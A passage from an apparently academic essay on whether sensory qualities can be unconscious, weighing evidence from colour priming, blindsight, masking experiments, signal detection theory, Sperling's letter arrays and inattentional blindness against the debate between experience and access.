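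Rosenthal considers this decisive. Participants saw the ring consciously but not the disc, yet the two matched in surface colour, so he concludes that both perceptual states had the same quality. But Norman and colleagues say that people can perceive a surface's colour without first having a colour sensation. On their reading, the brain worked out a property of the disc without any colour experience, which a unitarist can accept.

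An earlier experiment by Breitmeyer, Ro and Singhal (2004), reported in *Unconscious Color Priming Occurs at Stimulus- Not Percept-Dependent Levels of Processing*, had pointed to a simpler kind of processing. It used blue, green and white discs with blue and green rings. When the discs were visible, people confused white with blue on 23.3 per cent of trials and with green on only 6.45 per cent. If masked discs affected responses according to how they look, the white disc should have acted like the blue one, but it acted like the green one. Compared with a disc of the ring's own colour, it slowed responses to the blue ring by 24.5 milliseconds and to the green ring by only 3.2. The screen's green component supplied 68 per cent of the white disc's added brightness and its blue component 12 per cent, so priming seemed to follow wavelength rather than perceived colour.

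Norman and colleagues reply that the white disc did not match either ring in surface colour or reflected light, so another factor, such as contrast, may have caused the effect. Their own design separates surface colour from reflected light more cleanly, so it is a better test of whether unconscious processing registers more than wavelength.

A newer result is a bigger problem for quality-space theory. Rodrigues, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Feature-Tuning of Priming by Masked and Unmasked Stimuli*, used many colours instead of two or three. When people could see the prime, their responses became steadily slower as its colour got further from the target's, and distances calculated from these times correlated above 0.9 with people's ratings of similarity. When a mask hid the prime, response times were similar for all pairs of colours. If a quality is a place in a space, this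 test should have revealed an unconscious quality, but it didn't. The hidden primes may have been too weak to affect responses, in which case the experiment can't show how unconscious colours are arranged.

### The unitary reply

A unitarist can accept all the successful priming results too. Norman and colleagues' results show that the brain classified the disc's surface and that this affected a button press, but not that the classification had any of the blueness we know from experience. A paint-matching machine may distinguish shades that people can't, and nobody thinks it has color sensations.

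As in Polák's disagreement with Searle, part of the dispute is about the word "quality". Polák concedes that the dual model narrows the usual definition of phenomenality by leaving out subjective properties, but he defends the change because it helps explain unconscious perception. A unitarist may agree with him about everything that happens in the brain and still reject the new definition. Marvan avoids this problem by insisting that unconscious redness is the same redness we know from experience, but his claim needs stronger evidence. So far, no response or brain scan distinguishes a state with an unfelt redness from a state that merely tracks red things.

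Dualists reply that the unitary view leaves felt qualities without a function. Rosenthal argues that if a process without qualities can guide unconscious discrimination, it could also guide conscious discrimination. In Polák's version of the argument, either conscious responses have two sufficient causes, one of them redundant, or felt qualities play no part in causing them.

Coleman (2024), in *An Argument for Unconscious Mental Qualities*, supports the view that sensory qualities can be unconscious with the example of restless legs syndrome. Sufferers feel a crawling discomfort in their legs and move them to relieve it. The movements continue at night, including in dreamless sleep, and neuroscientists assume that the same brain condition is responsible day and night. If whatever moves the sleeper's legs had no sensory quality, it would presumably also be present during the day and be enough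 to move the legs then, so the discomfort would cause nothing. Coleman thinks it is more plausible that the sleeper has the same discomfort without feeling it.

This argument is stronger than the one from priming because it concerns a single condition in the same person. A unitarist could still reply that the sleeper might briefly feel the discomfort and then forget it. Alternatively, the daytime feeling might consist of the night-time brain activity plus something more, and cause movement only through the activity that also occurs in sleep. The extra part, which makes the discomfort felt, would then make no difference to the movement.

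But dualists face much the same problem. If the unfelt quality moves the legs by itself, being conscious of it adds nothing to the movement either. Rosenthal accepts this sort of result, and doubts that being conscious makes a state much more useful. Marvan is less willing to accept it, and suggests that the main function of conscious perception may be to connect sensory states fully to behaviour. He admits that this limits any argument that infers similar qualities from similar behaviour.

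### Contents that seem to need consciousness

Even if some simple qualities can be unconscious, it doesn't follow that all contents can. In *Troubles with the Orthogonality Thesis*, Hvorecký (2024) argues against the general claim that consciousness and content vary independently, so that anything conscious could also occur unconsciously with its character unchanged. He describes dualists, who hold this view, as thinking that content is "fully baked" before it becomes conscious. Since their claim is general, one counterexample would refute it.

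His best case is the *McGurk effect*. If a voice says "ba" while a face mouths "ga", people often hear "da". Terry Palmer and Ashley Ramsey found that this happens only if people consciously see the lips, although they may be unaware of combining what they see with what they hear. Hearing "da" therefore depends on consciously seeing the lips, so consciousness helps determine what people hear.

Hvorecký mentions two answers that dualists could give. The process that makes things conscious could operate more than once, first on the lips and then on the combined sound. Or the history of "da" might not matter, provided that it was briefly unconscious just before it was heard. Both answers are consistent, and the first seems natural, since a cause of a quality need not be part of it. But both require dualists to give up the idea that consciousness has no influence on which qualities a person has,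 and nobody has yet shown that an unconscious "da" comes before the conscious one.

Marvan's idea of a "finishing line" is a more developed form of the second answer. If a red circle and a green circle alternate in the same place fewer than about 10 times a second, people see the colours alternate. At faster rates they see a steady yellow, but cells in the early visual areas follow the alternation up to about 30 times a second. Marvan proposes that the yellow also forms unconsciously and then crosses the line into consciousness, while the rapid red and green remain unconscious qualities that nobody can experience. The dual model requires only that every conscious quality was first unconscious, so it can allow unconscious qualities that never become conscious. The cells' responses show that the brain registers the alternation, but not that an unconscious yellow exists.

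Hvorecký's other examples come from outside the senses. Someone in conscious terror trembles, screams and can't think about anything else, and Hvorecký doubts that an unconscious state could have all these effects. He also doubts that there are unconscious versions of very detailed thoughts, such as hoping that a company's shares won't lose more than 15 per cent today. He is more cautious about Błażej Skrzypulec's claim that only conscious vision sorts colours into categories, such as counting both ruby and crimson as red, because the sorting may be due to language.

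The example of terror is less persuasive than the McGurk effect. Unconscious terror might have the same quality as conscious terror but weaker effects, as Marvan already allows for sensations. Dualists could also limit their view to the senses, but Polák and Marvan offered a single mechanism for cognitive, emotional and sensory contents, and they would lose that generality.

Hvorecký suggests that a content becomes conscious when the brain has gradually enriched it enough in the respects that matter for its type, without a separate process that makes it conscious. For an emotion these respects might include vividness and the power to motivate, and for a perception, having a perspective. He calls this outline speculative. It implies that conscious pains, colours and hopes would have no single shared mechanism that makes them conscious, whereas the dual model predicts that they do.

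## Blindsight and experiments with matched performance

If the dual model is right, a brain injury could remove someone's consciousness of a sensory state but leave the state itself intact. Blindsight seems to fit this description better than any other condition. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, can correctly guess facts about things they deny seeing, such as whether a letter is an X or an O.

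### One patient's scores

*Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reviews the evidence on GY, the most studied blindsight patient. When he was eight, a traffic accident destroyed nearly all of his left primary visual cortex, which serves the right side of the visual field, sparing only a small part that serves the centre of vision. As a boy he used to walk into lamp posts. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright white spot, about as large as a thumbnail at arm's length, on his blind side, he consistently reported not seeing it.

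Other experimenters didn't let GY answer "nothing". Robert Kentridge and colleagues flashed a black disc during one of two short periods, and GY had to say which. He did this very well at some places in his blind field without reporting any awareness of the disc. In some conditions, he also judged which way something was moving correctly almost every time.

Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side than on his blind side, so that he was equally accurate on both. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side but only 3 per cent on the blind side.

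### Sensitivity and caution

Many researchers think such results show that GY perceives things unconsciously. Others think he may just be reluctant to say he sees them. *Signal detection theory* is central to this dispute because it separates how well a person can detect something from how readily she says she has.

Suppose Ana has to say, on each of many trials, whether a faint light came on. Her visual system produces a signal on every trial, even when there is no light, and the signal's strength varies at random. Without a light, the strengths form a bell curve around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. With a light, they form a curve of the same shape around 1.5. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is her *sensitivity*, or *d′*, which here is 1.5.

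The curves overlap, so Ana needs a threshold, called her *criterion*, above which she will say "yes". If she is cautious and sets it at 2, which is 0.5 above the average signal for lights, she says "yes" on 31 per cent of trials with a light and 2 per cent of trials without one.

Now the light comes on in one of two periods, and Ana has to say which. She needs no criterion, because she can pick the period with the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 1.5. Because both signals vary, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. She is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens 86 per cent of the time.

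The table shows what happens if only her criterion changes.

| Criterion (above the no-light average) | "Yes" when there is a light | "Yes" when there is none | Correct choice of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 86% |
| 2 | 31% | 2% | 86% |
| 2.75 | 11% | 0.3% | 86% |

In the bottom row, Ana denies seeing nearly nine in ten lights, yet she usually picks the right period. The same signal produces both results, so they alone don't show that she has a second, unconscious kind of vision.

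### Phillips's argument

Phillips thinks blindsight works the same way. In his view, patients do consciously see things in the blind field, but what they see is so faint and strange that they don't call it seeing.

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, was about 2 when he had to say whether something was there and about 0 when he had to choose between two periods. The bottom row of the table corresponds to a criterion of 2 measured this way. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity in the two tasks matched, as expected if both relied on one signal.

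For still stimuli, GY was better at choosing between periods than his yes-or-no answers predicted, which seems to suggest that some information was available for guessing but not for seeing. Azzopardi and Cowey later offered another explanation, which Phillips adopts. If GY's criterion varied from trial to trial, his yes-or-no answers would make him look less sensitive than he was. For example, if Ana's criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, her *d′* of 1.5 would appear to be 1.06. This wouldn't affect her choices between periods, because she doesn't need a criterion to make them.

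Phillips also denies that equal accuracy implies equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell whether to stop from the position of the lit lamp in a traffic light, so he may do as well as other drivers without seeing the colours they see. GY's experience on his blind side could also differ from ordinary sight, which might make him more cautious about reporting it.

Another experiment seemed to show that GY could not be conscious of the stimuli. Persaud and Cowey asked him to name the part of the blind field where a striped patch had *not* appeared. With a high-contrast patch, he wrongly chose its actual location 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when they asked him where it was (64 per cent). They reasoned that if he had seen the patch consciously, he would have avoided that location. Phillips suggests that GY may have followed a rule of choosing the location with the stronger signal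 unless he *saw* the patch, in which case he chose the other. If he had a very strict standard for counting the patch as seen, he would almost never have chosen the other location.

Reports from other patients give Phillips some support. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, replicated the usual blindsight findings with patient GR, but a third experiment suggested that she had weak conscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) notes that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose among four answers, from "no experience" to "clear experience", though the paper doesn't rule out that blindsight is real.

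However, a finer scale doesn't remove the problem of caution. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in which people watched a stream of textures and pressed a button whenever they saw a square. In some blocks they lost a little money for each square they missed, and in others for each false report. Sensitivity changed little (*d′* was 2.12 and 2.39), but the criterion moved from −0.30 to 0.73. On the standard signal detection model, this means people reported about 91 per cent of the squares in the first case and 68 per cent in the second. In another experiment, fines also shifted people's answers on the four-point scale, even though they were told to describe only what they experienced.

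When a patient who denies seeing anything on a two-point scale chooses "weak experience" on a four-point one, she may be describing an experience she also had when she used the two-point scale. But the four-point scale may also have made her more willing to give a positive answer.

### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients experience something. When Stoerig and Barth asked the patient GY about being "aware" instead of "seeing", he answered positively across almost all of his blind field. But Michel and Lau think a vague sense that something happened can't explain how he tells one shape from another. For example, a patient might learn to recognise that her eyes move when something appears, and so know that something is there without knowing what it is.

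Michel and Lau make a similar point about a patient called SL. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested her on the orientation, colour, contrast and movement of stimuli. Phillips cites her reports of awareness as support for his view. Michel and Lau reply that her awareness can't be what makes discrimination possible, because she reported awareness on more than half the trials but did no better than chance in four of the five tasks.

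General caution doesn't explain GY's reports either. In Persaud's experiment he could bet money on his answers, and he bet high as often on the blind side as on the good one. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely on the blind side. He seemed to know that he was doing well there, but not on which trials. Assuming that he detected the stimuli equally well on both sides, caution could still explain the difference between 43 and 3 per cent, but only if his criterion for *seeing* was about 1.7 standard deviations stricter on the blind side. Michel and Lau doubt that he could have kept up such a difference, since people with normal vision are bad at using different criteria for different places.

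Michel and Lau's main disagreement with Phillips is about what a criterion is. Phillips treats GY's criterion as a standard for giving an answer. Michel and Lau think there may also be a *perceptual* criterion, a level of activity that the brain's sensory signals must reach before a person experiences anything. For example, cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but we don't then experience a faint one. If brain damage raised this threshold, GY could have useful signals that he never experienced, and his "no" answers might be accurate reports that he saw nothing.

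In one experiment, researchers altered the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex of mice. This shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on their sensitivity. The changes in activity were too unpredictable for the mice to have adapted their strategy, so the shift in criterion came from the sensory signals. This is good evidence that criteria can depend on perception, though it doesn't show that the mice's experience changed.

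Michel and Lau also use the perceptual criterion to explain why GY's answers about still objects were unstable. People normally say "yes" when they see something, so experience keeps their standard steady. GY had no experience to guide him when the experimenter pressed him to use a looser standard. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same difference between tasks in two monkeys with similar damage, which were more sensitive when choosing a location than when indicating whether a target was present. The difference disappeared when the monkeys saw faint targets on the undamaged side.

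The mismatch is therefore not unique to GY, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because either an unstable standard for answering or a lack of experience could produce the same responses. Signal detection theory describes the distribution of signals and the threshold for a response, but it doesn't determine whether having a signal below that threshold feels like anything.

### A missing quality or an unfelt one?

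If Phillips is right, GY has faint visual experiences with some felt quality, and there is something it is like for him to have them. Blindsight then doesn't separate the qualitative side from the subjective side, and shows only that patients can be poor judges of what they see.

If Michel and Lau are right, GY can discriminate shapes without visually experiencing them. Fletcher (2020) argues in *The challenge presented by dissociations and synaesthesia* that such cases refute philosophers who think all perception is conscious. But a unitarist can deny that all perception is conscious and say that GY's brain detects the difference between two shapes without producing any visual quality. A dualist will say that the quality is there and GY isn't conscious of it. This follows quite directly from Rosenthal's theory, since a quality is whatever plays the right part in telling stimuli apart, and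 GY can tell them apart.

GY's scores are the same on both accounts. He is also conscious of other things throughout, an objection Searle raised about blindsight patients in general, so his case isn't an example of a quality in a creature with no point of view.

GY's case also poses a difficulty for the dual reading. Marvan and Polák suggested that qualities form as signals first sweep through the visual areas. GY has lost most of the first of these areas, so the signals have to take other routes. His injury may therefore have damaged the process that forms qualities as well as the one that makes them conscious. A patient with intact visual areas who fails to notice a face would be a better example for dualists.

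GY's experience on his blind side seems to differ in kind from his normal vision. When Stoerig and Barth looked for a still stimulus on his good side that matched it, he called everything he could see there simply "visual" and "no match at all". This suggests a change in quality, but he still had something to compare.

### Two kinds of masking

People with normal vision can also be equally accurate in two conditions but report seeing the stimulus more often in one of them. Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, called this *relative blindsight*. They briefly showed a white square or diamond, followed by a mask that fitted around it. Participants said which shape it was and then whether they had seen it or guessed. The mask interferes most at an intermediate delay, so an earlier mask and a later one can leave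 people equally accurate. Accuracy was about the same when the mask began 33 or 100 milliseconds after the shape, but with the shorter delay participants were more likely to say that they had guessed.

They then scanned people's brains. Many areas were more active when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes, but only one area, in the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (towards the upper side of the front of the brain), was more active with the later mask than with the earlier one. Lau and Passingham concluded that the prefrontal cortex matters for the "essentially subjective aspects" of conscious perception. "Subjective" here refers to people's reports that they saw the shape, not to for-me-ness, which the experiment didn't measure separately from the look of the shape.

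Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, think people in the two conditions were looking at different things. With a short delay, the shape and the mask merge into one image, and the only clue to the shape is four small black triangles where the background shows through. With a longer delay, the shape appears by itself. People could work out the answer from the triangles and still be reluctant to say they had *seen* a diamond.

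They first repeated the experiment with 30 students. Accuracy was about the same at delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds, and people again reported seeing the shape less often at 35. They then changed the task so that people used the same clue at every delay, asking them whether a dot was missing from the left or right column of a small pattern. Accuracy matched at 28 and 250 milliseconds and at 56 and 112, and reports of seeing also matched within each pair. In a third experiment, changing the instructions from "if you actually saw the target" to "if you think that you saw the target" raised the number of "seen" answers without changing accuracy.

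This is a serious objection to the original experiment, and other work supports it. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, found that the effect disappeared when they measured performance in a forced-choice task that doesn't depend on a criterion. Rajananda, Zhu and Peters (2020), in *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception*, looked for a similar effect with emotional faces using a bias-free task and found none.

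Defenders of relative blindsight also have evidence from mathematical models. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, report that Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau repeated the 2006 result and compared several models of it. The best-fitting models had two stages, in which one process identifies the shape and a later process evaluates it and determines what people report. Higher-order theories predict this structure. But the later stage could be a judgement about an experience that has already happened, rather than the process that makes it conscious.

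The same ambiguity affects the brain evidence. Morales and colleagues cite studies in which disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses made people worse at knowing when they were right, but no worse at the task. That shows the area matters for judging one's own perception, but people who are bad at judging what they see may still see it. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of recordings made inside the human brain, finds no consensus on whether the brain activity that underlies consciousness includes prefrontal regions.

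Dualists can say that the same unconscious diamond quality forms in both masking conditions and becomes conscious more often in one of them. Unitarists who accept the criticism hold that people have two different experiences, a merged figure and a separate diamond, and that each has its own quality and is like something for the person. Unitarists who reject the criticism can say that the diamond quality occurs on fewer trials when the mask comes early. A participant who presses "guessed" denies having seen the diamond, but the experimenter can't tell from this whether a diamond quality occurred without being for her.

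### Should researchers match performance?

Researchers match performance because a person who sees something consciously usually also processes it better. If they compare a clear shape with a barely visible one, any difference they find could come from the stronger signal rather than from consciousness.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, objects that signal strength might be *part* of consciousness. He compares signal strength and consciousness to bone length and height. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning, when the tissue between their bones is less compressed, so height can vary while bone length stays the same. But a researcher who wanted to know whether height helps in basketball would be foolish to compare only people with equally long bones, because that would remove most of the differences in height she wanted to study.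 The fact that one thing can vary while another stays the same doesn't show that the second is a mere confound.

He applies this to global workspace theory, on which a content is conscious when it is widely available for reasoning, memory, report and the like. If this availability is part of what lets people tell two stimuli apart, then matching people on that ability removes part of their consciousness from the comparison. So researchers can't assume that matching leaves consciousness out of the match and then use matched experiments as evidence against the theory.

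Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied in the comments. Michel worries that many "unconscious" conditions involve hardly any vision. He argues that an experimenter who blurred people's sight until they were nearly blind would wrongly conclude that every visual ability requires consciousness, and he thinks strong masks have much the same effect. Lau answered that blindsight patients deny seeing things they identify correctly 80 or 90 per cent of the time, which is not a small discrepancy like the morning centimetre.

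Michel is clearly right about masks that leave almost no signal. But Lau's reply assumes that patients' denials are accurate, which Phillips disputes. A worry like Schwitzgebel's also arises in the dispute about subjectivity. If for-me-ness is a kind of availability, as some representationalists believe, an experiment that equalises what people can do with a stimulus may also equalise part of the subjective side.

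### When reports exceed performance

People with blindsight report seeing less than their performance would suggest. In *subjective inflation*, by contrast, people feel surer of what they saw, or describe it as more vivid, than their ability to tell things apart would support.

Morales and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose people have to decide whether a pattern leans left or right. Evidence for "right" is positive and evidence for "left" is negative. People feel confident when the evidence is above 2 or below −2.

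- In condition A, a right-leaning pattern gives evidence that averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1.
- In condition B, it gives evidence that averages 2, with a standard deviation of 2.

In both conditions the average evidence is one standard deviation above zero, so people are right 84 per cent of the time. But they are confident on 16 per cent of trials in A and 52 per cent in B. This is because accuracy depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise, while confidence depends on the absolute size of the evidence, and both the signal and the noise are larger in B.

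Ai Koizumi and colleagues tested this with moving dots. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the others moved at random. When the experimenters added more dots but kept the same proportion moving together, people became more confident but no more accurate. Other researchers got the same result with striped patterns by raising the contrast of both the stripes and the background noise.

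Attention may also matter. Morales and colleagues cite a study in which people were less confident, but no less accurate, when a brain network involved in attention was more active just before the stimulus. This fits the idea that people overestimate how well they see things outside their attention. Lau lists peripheral vision among the cases in which reported experience does not match performance.

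Sound can have a similar effect on sight. *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* (2025) describes an experiment in which people reported how many flashes they saw while hearing two or three beeps. Their reports shifted towards the number of beeps. For flashes presented across the blind spot, where the eye has no light receptors, the beeps changed the criterion but not sensitivity. Michel and Lau think this kind of illusion changes what people see, not just how they answer. Most people who experience it would probably agree, but the measured shift in criterion would be the same either way.

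Inflation seems to be the reverse of blindsight, with plenty of subjective experience and too little quality behind it. Higher-order theorists can explain it with Rosenthal's theory. If a person's thought represents her sensation as more vivid than it is, her experience will be as vivid as the thought represents it to be. A unitarist can reply that the experience of the denser dots is richer, because there are more dots to see, but that the richness doesn't help with judging their direction. She can also say that confidence is a belief about one's answer, which may be too strong even when the experience is ordinary.

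Even on the higher-order explanation, the subjective side of experience doesn't occur without the qualitative side. The person with the inflated experience still sees vivid dots, and their vividness is part of how things look to her. On Rosenthal's account, the same thought produces the extra vividness and makes it present to her. Inflation separates the felt quality from the sensory state that normally accompanies it. It may therefore show that an experience can go beyond the information a person has, but not that an experience can be for someone without having any particular feel.

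## Experiments on seeing more than one can report

People who glimpse a card full of letters often insist that they saw more letters than they can name. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) devised a test of whether they had taken in more than they could report. Ned Block later used the results to argue that people experience more than they have access to, meaning more than they can use in reasoning, speech and action.

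### Sperling's letters

George Sperling showed cards to five observers for 50 milliseconds at a time. The fullest cards had 12 symbols, a mixture of letters and digits in three rows of four. When he asked observers to write down every symbol, they got 4.3 right on average. They got about the same number from cards with only six or eight symbols, and showing a card for half a second instead of 15 milliseconds made no real difference. The limit therefore seemed to be in memory, not in what they could see.

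A teacher can estimate how much a pupil knows from a few questions, as long as the pupil can't predict them. Sperling applied the same idea by playing a tone just after the card vanished. A high, middle or low tone signaled that observers should write down only the top, middle or bottom row.

If an observer had only 4.3 symbols available from the whole card, she should have reported about 1.4 (4.3 ÷ 3) of the four symbols in the row the tone indicated. Observers actually reported about three. They didn't know which row the tone would indicate until the card had gone, so they must have had about three symbols available in every row. Sperling multiplied the average score for a row by three, which gave 9.1 of the 12 symbols, with the five observers' averages ranging from 8.1 to 11.0. He regarded these figures as a minimum, since people might do better under slightly different conditions.

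The extra symbols were available only briefly. When the tone came a second after the card vanished, observers got only 38 per cent of the row right, equivalent to 4.6 symbols from the whole card. That is hardly more than they could report without a tone.

Most observers said that the letters still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after the card disappeared. Sperling concluded that the information remained briefly as a fading visual image, but by "visual image" he meant that observers behave as though the card were still there. His figure of 9.1 measures how much information observers could use if asked in time, not how many letters they experienced.

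### Block's argument and its rival

Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh*, takes the step from information to experience:

1. Observers say that they see all or almost all of the symbols.
2. They can name most of any row after the card has gone, so they still have information about the specific shapes in every row.
3. Working memory, which holds what people are currently thinking about or reporting, has room for only about four of them.
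4. The best explanation is that observers experience nearly all the specific shapes but have access to only about four.

Philosophers call this the *overflow* argument. Block supports it with an experiment in which Rogier Landman and colleagues showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then another set of rectangles. A line pointed to one rectangle in the second set, and people had to say whether its orientation had changed. They performed as if they had kept track of only four rectangles, although they said they had seen all or almost all of them. When the line appeared earlier, during the blank, they kept track of more.

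The rival explanation is that observers experience a card full of letters without experiencing the particular shape of each one. The tone then directs attention to one row, and previously unconscious information enters experience. This would explain both the high scores and the claim to have seen everything. Block himself allows that observers can apply a general concept, such as "letter or digit", to the whole card, and someone who says she saw all the letters may mean only that she saw they were letters.

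This reading has several versions. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* describes the *partial awareness* hypothesis, on which a person has access to some features of a stimulus but not others. Usher, Bronfman and colleagues, in *Consciousness without report*, consider the possibility that people experience only statistical summaries of what they aren't attending to, such as how varied the colours are. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, also argues that Block's evidence leaves the link between experience and access intact.

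Block has to say that a definite shape was part of the experience before the tone, and his opponents have to say that someone can experience letters without experiencing any particular letters. Neither claim is absurd. The print at the edge of an open newspaper looks like print, but it's hard to say whether each letter there looks like a particular letter. Sperling's scores can't settle which side is right, because both agree that the information was there.

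Even if Block is right, it isn't clear how inaccessible the unreported letters were. An observer could have named any of them if the tone had picked their row, though she couldn't use them all at once. On Block's original definition, a content needs only to be *ready* for use to be accessible, so each letter might count.

Balog (2007), in *Access to Phenomenality*, distinguishes access to what an experience is about from access to the experience itself. She agrees with Block that an experience doesn't require the first kind of access, but thinks it may still require the second. Sperling's observers seem to have had the second kind, since they readily said that they had seen a whole card of letters.

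None of this separates quality from subjectivity. If an observer experienced 12 definite shapes, each shape looked some way to her, so her experience of it had a subject as well as a quality. This is true even of the letters she couldn't name, which were not in working memory.

### A sound that people notice when it stops

Sperling's letters were available for a moment, whereas Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023), in *Experiencing without knowing?*, looked for an experience that people deny having while they are having it. They start from a case like Block's example of the drill. When a refrigerator stops humming, someone absorbed in work may realise that she had been hearing it, and even know what it sounded like.

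In the experiment, each participant heard two everyday sounds, such as a barking dog and a ringing phone, together with a tone. On two thirds of the 48 trials, a quiet hiss called pink noise also played. The experimenters asked questions such as "do you hear cats?" while turning off the sounds one at a time, until only the pink noise remained. They then asked whether the participant could hear anything, turned off the noise, and asked whether she had noticed a change. Finally, they played two different pink noises and asked which had been playing.

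Amir and colleagues tested 103 people but analysed only the 40 who, on at least four trials, denied hearing anything and then noticed the noise stop. The table gives the results for this group. The percentages of correct choices are converted from the odds in the study's statistical model, and chance is 50 per cent.

| Heard the noise while it played? | Noticed the change? | Share of trials | Correct choice of noise |
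|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 57.2% | 82% |
| No | Yes | 24.0% | 71% |
| No | No | 18.8% | 54% |

The middle row is the important one, because participants had denied hearing the noise yet could often tell afterwards which noise it had been. The 54 per cent in the bottom row was not significantly better than guessing. The noise was the same whether or not people noticed the change, so Amir and colleagues argue that unconscious processing should also have been the same and can't explain why people did better when they noticed.

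That inference is weak because the experimenters sorted the trials by how people responded, and the same sound doesn't always affect the brain in the same way. If a participant's brain happened to process the noise more strongly on some trials, she would be more likely on those trials both to notice it stopping and to recognise it later, even if she never consciously heard it. The difference between the two rows was also only just significant (*p* = 0.048) and came from the 20 people who had enough trials of each kind.

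The denials aren't entirely reliable either. Participants were slightly less confident of their answers in the middle row (3.88 on a five-point scale) than in the other two (about 4.2), so some may have heard something faint and said no.

A second experiment tested whether people could have identified the sound from the moment it stopped. Another 40 participants heard a tone that ended in a short burst of pink noise. Even when they reported hearing the noise, they identified it no better than chance if it lasted 30 or 40 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds they were correct about 58 per cent of the time, well below the 71 per cent in the table. This makes the explanation less likely, but Amir and colleagues accept that the end of a sound one has got used to may differ from the end of a brief one.

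Participants might also have heard the noise only in retrospect. Amir and colleagues mention research by Claire Sergent and others in which a cue that came after a stimulus led people to experience it. They reply that people in those studies experienced the stimulus as happening then, whereas their own participants realised that they *had been* hearing something. The reports do differ in this way, but a feeling of having heard something can be mistaken, as other memories can.

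If the participants were right that they had been hearing the noise without access to it, the experiment separates experience from access at the time. It does not separate the hiss from its being there for someone, because *they* were hearing it. Liad Mudrik, the senior member of the team, has since moved towards describing such results differently. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose reframing the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness to unify theories that explain consciousness by sensory processes with those that explain it by cognitive ones.

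### Inattentional blindness

Someone counting the passes in a basketball game may fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, and many take it to show that people aren't conscious of what they don't attend to. Block has suggested that people might see the gorilla without having access to it. Both interpretations are based on people's reports that they noticed nothing unusual.

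Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested those statements in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the simplest, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told that there had been a red line and asked which side it was on, 63.6 per cent of those 107 were right.

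This result is about the group, since each person could be surprised only once. If 27 people in every hundred had known the side and the other 73 had guessed, the group would have scored about the same (27 + 36.5 = 63.5). So the result doesn't show that everyone who missed the line was faintly aware of it. In another experiment, even the 204 people who said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance.

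In the largest experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the sides of a box while an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds. The 2,339 people who missed it could identify its colour and shape slightly better than chance, but not which side it had been on. The effects were tiny, with sensitivities of 0.12 and 0.23, which correspond to about 52 and 55 per cent correct for someone with no preference for either answer.

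Nartker and colleagues also showed some people no extra object, which let them use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from caution. People said yes 71 per cent of the time when there was an object and 7 per cent when there wasn't. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have said yes about 84 and 16 per cent of the time. So some of the people researchers would normally count as blind to the object were probably just cautious.

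Nartker and colleagues tentatively conclude that inattention weakens awareness without eliminating it. They admit that the correct answers could come from unconscious processing, as many believe they do in blindsight. Either way, the results don't provide a case of experience without access. If people did faintly see the shape, at least some of them had access to it, since they could report its colour when asked directly.

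### Could anyone confirm an experience without access?

Block discusses a patient called G.K. who, like those in Marvan's argument, denies seeing a face that activates the face area of his brain. Cohen and Dennett (2011) argue that no investigation could ever tell whether G.K. experiences the face without having access to it. If he reported the face, he would have access to it. If he doesn't report it and it has no effect on what he says or does, a researcher can only point to activity in his brain, and researchers connect that activity with experience because other people report faces when they have it. Cohen and Dennett conclude that theories which separate experience from function are unfalsifiable and lie outside science.

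Daniel Dennett had already argued in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* that global accessibility *is* consciousness, not a cause of it. He compares consciousness to fame, because nobody becomes famous first and gets known by many people afterwards.

Block answers this kind of objection in his 2007 paper. He distinguishes the claim that access is part of what experience is from the claim that access is only how we find out about it. If access is only how we find out, G.K. might be experiencing a face, and the difficulty is a practical one about evidence. Block compares it with measurement, where every estimate of error depends on other measurements. Despite this apparent circularity, astronomers can measure the moon's diameter by several methods, model how each method goes wrong, and test the models. Researchers could likewise look for the theory that best explains all the evidence, including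 evidence about the brain, and use it to judge cases in which reports may be wrong.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing could count as evidence. Scientists accept many things they can't observe directly, and few people now think the moon's mass depends on how we measure it. Block admits that experience may be a harder case, because nobody understands how a brain process gives rise to it.

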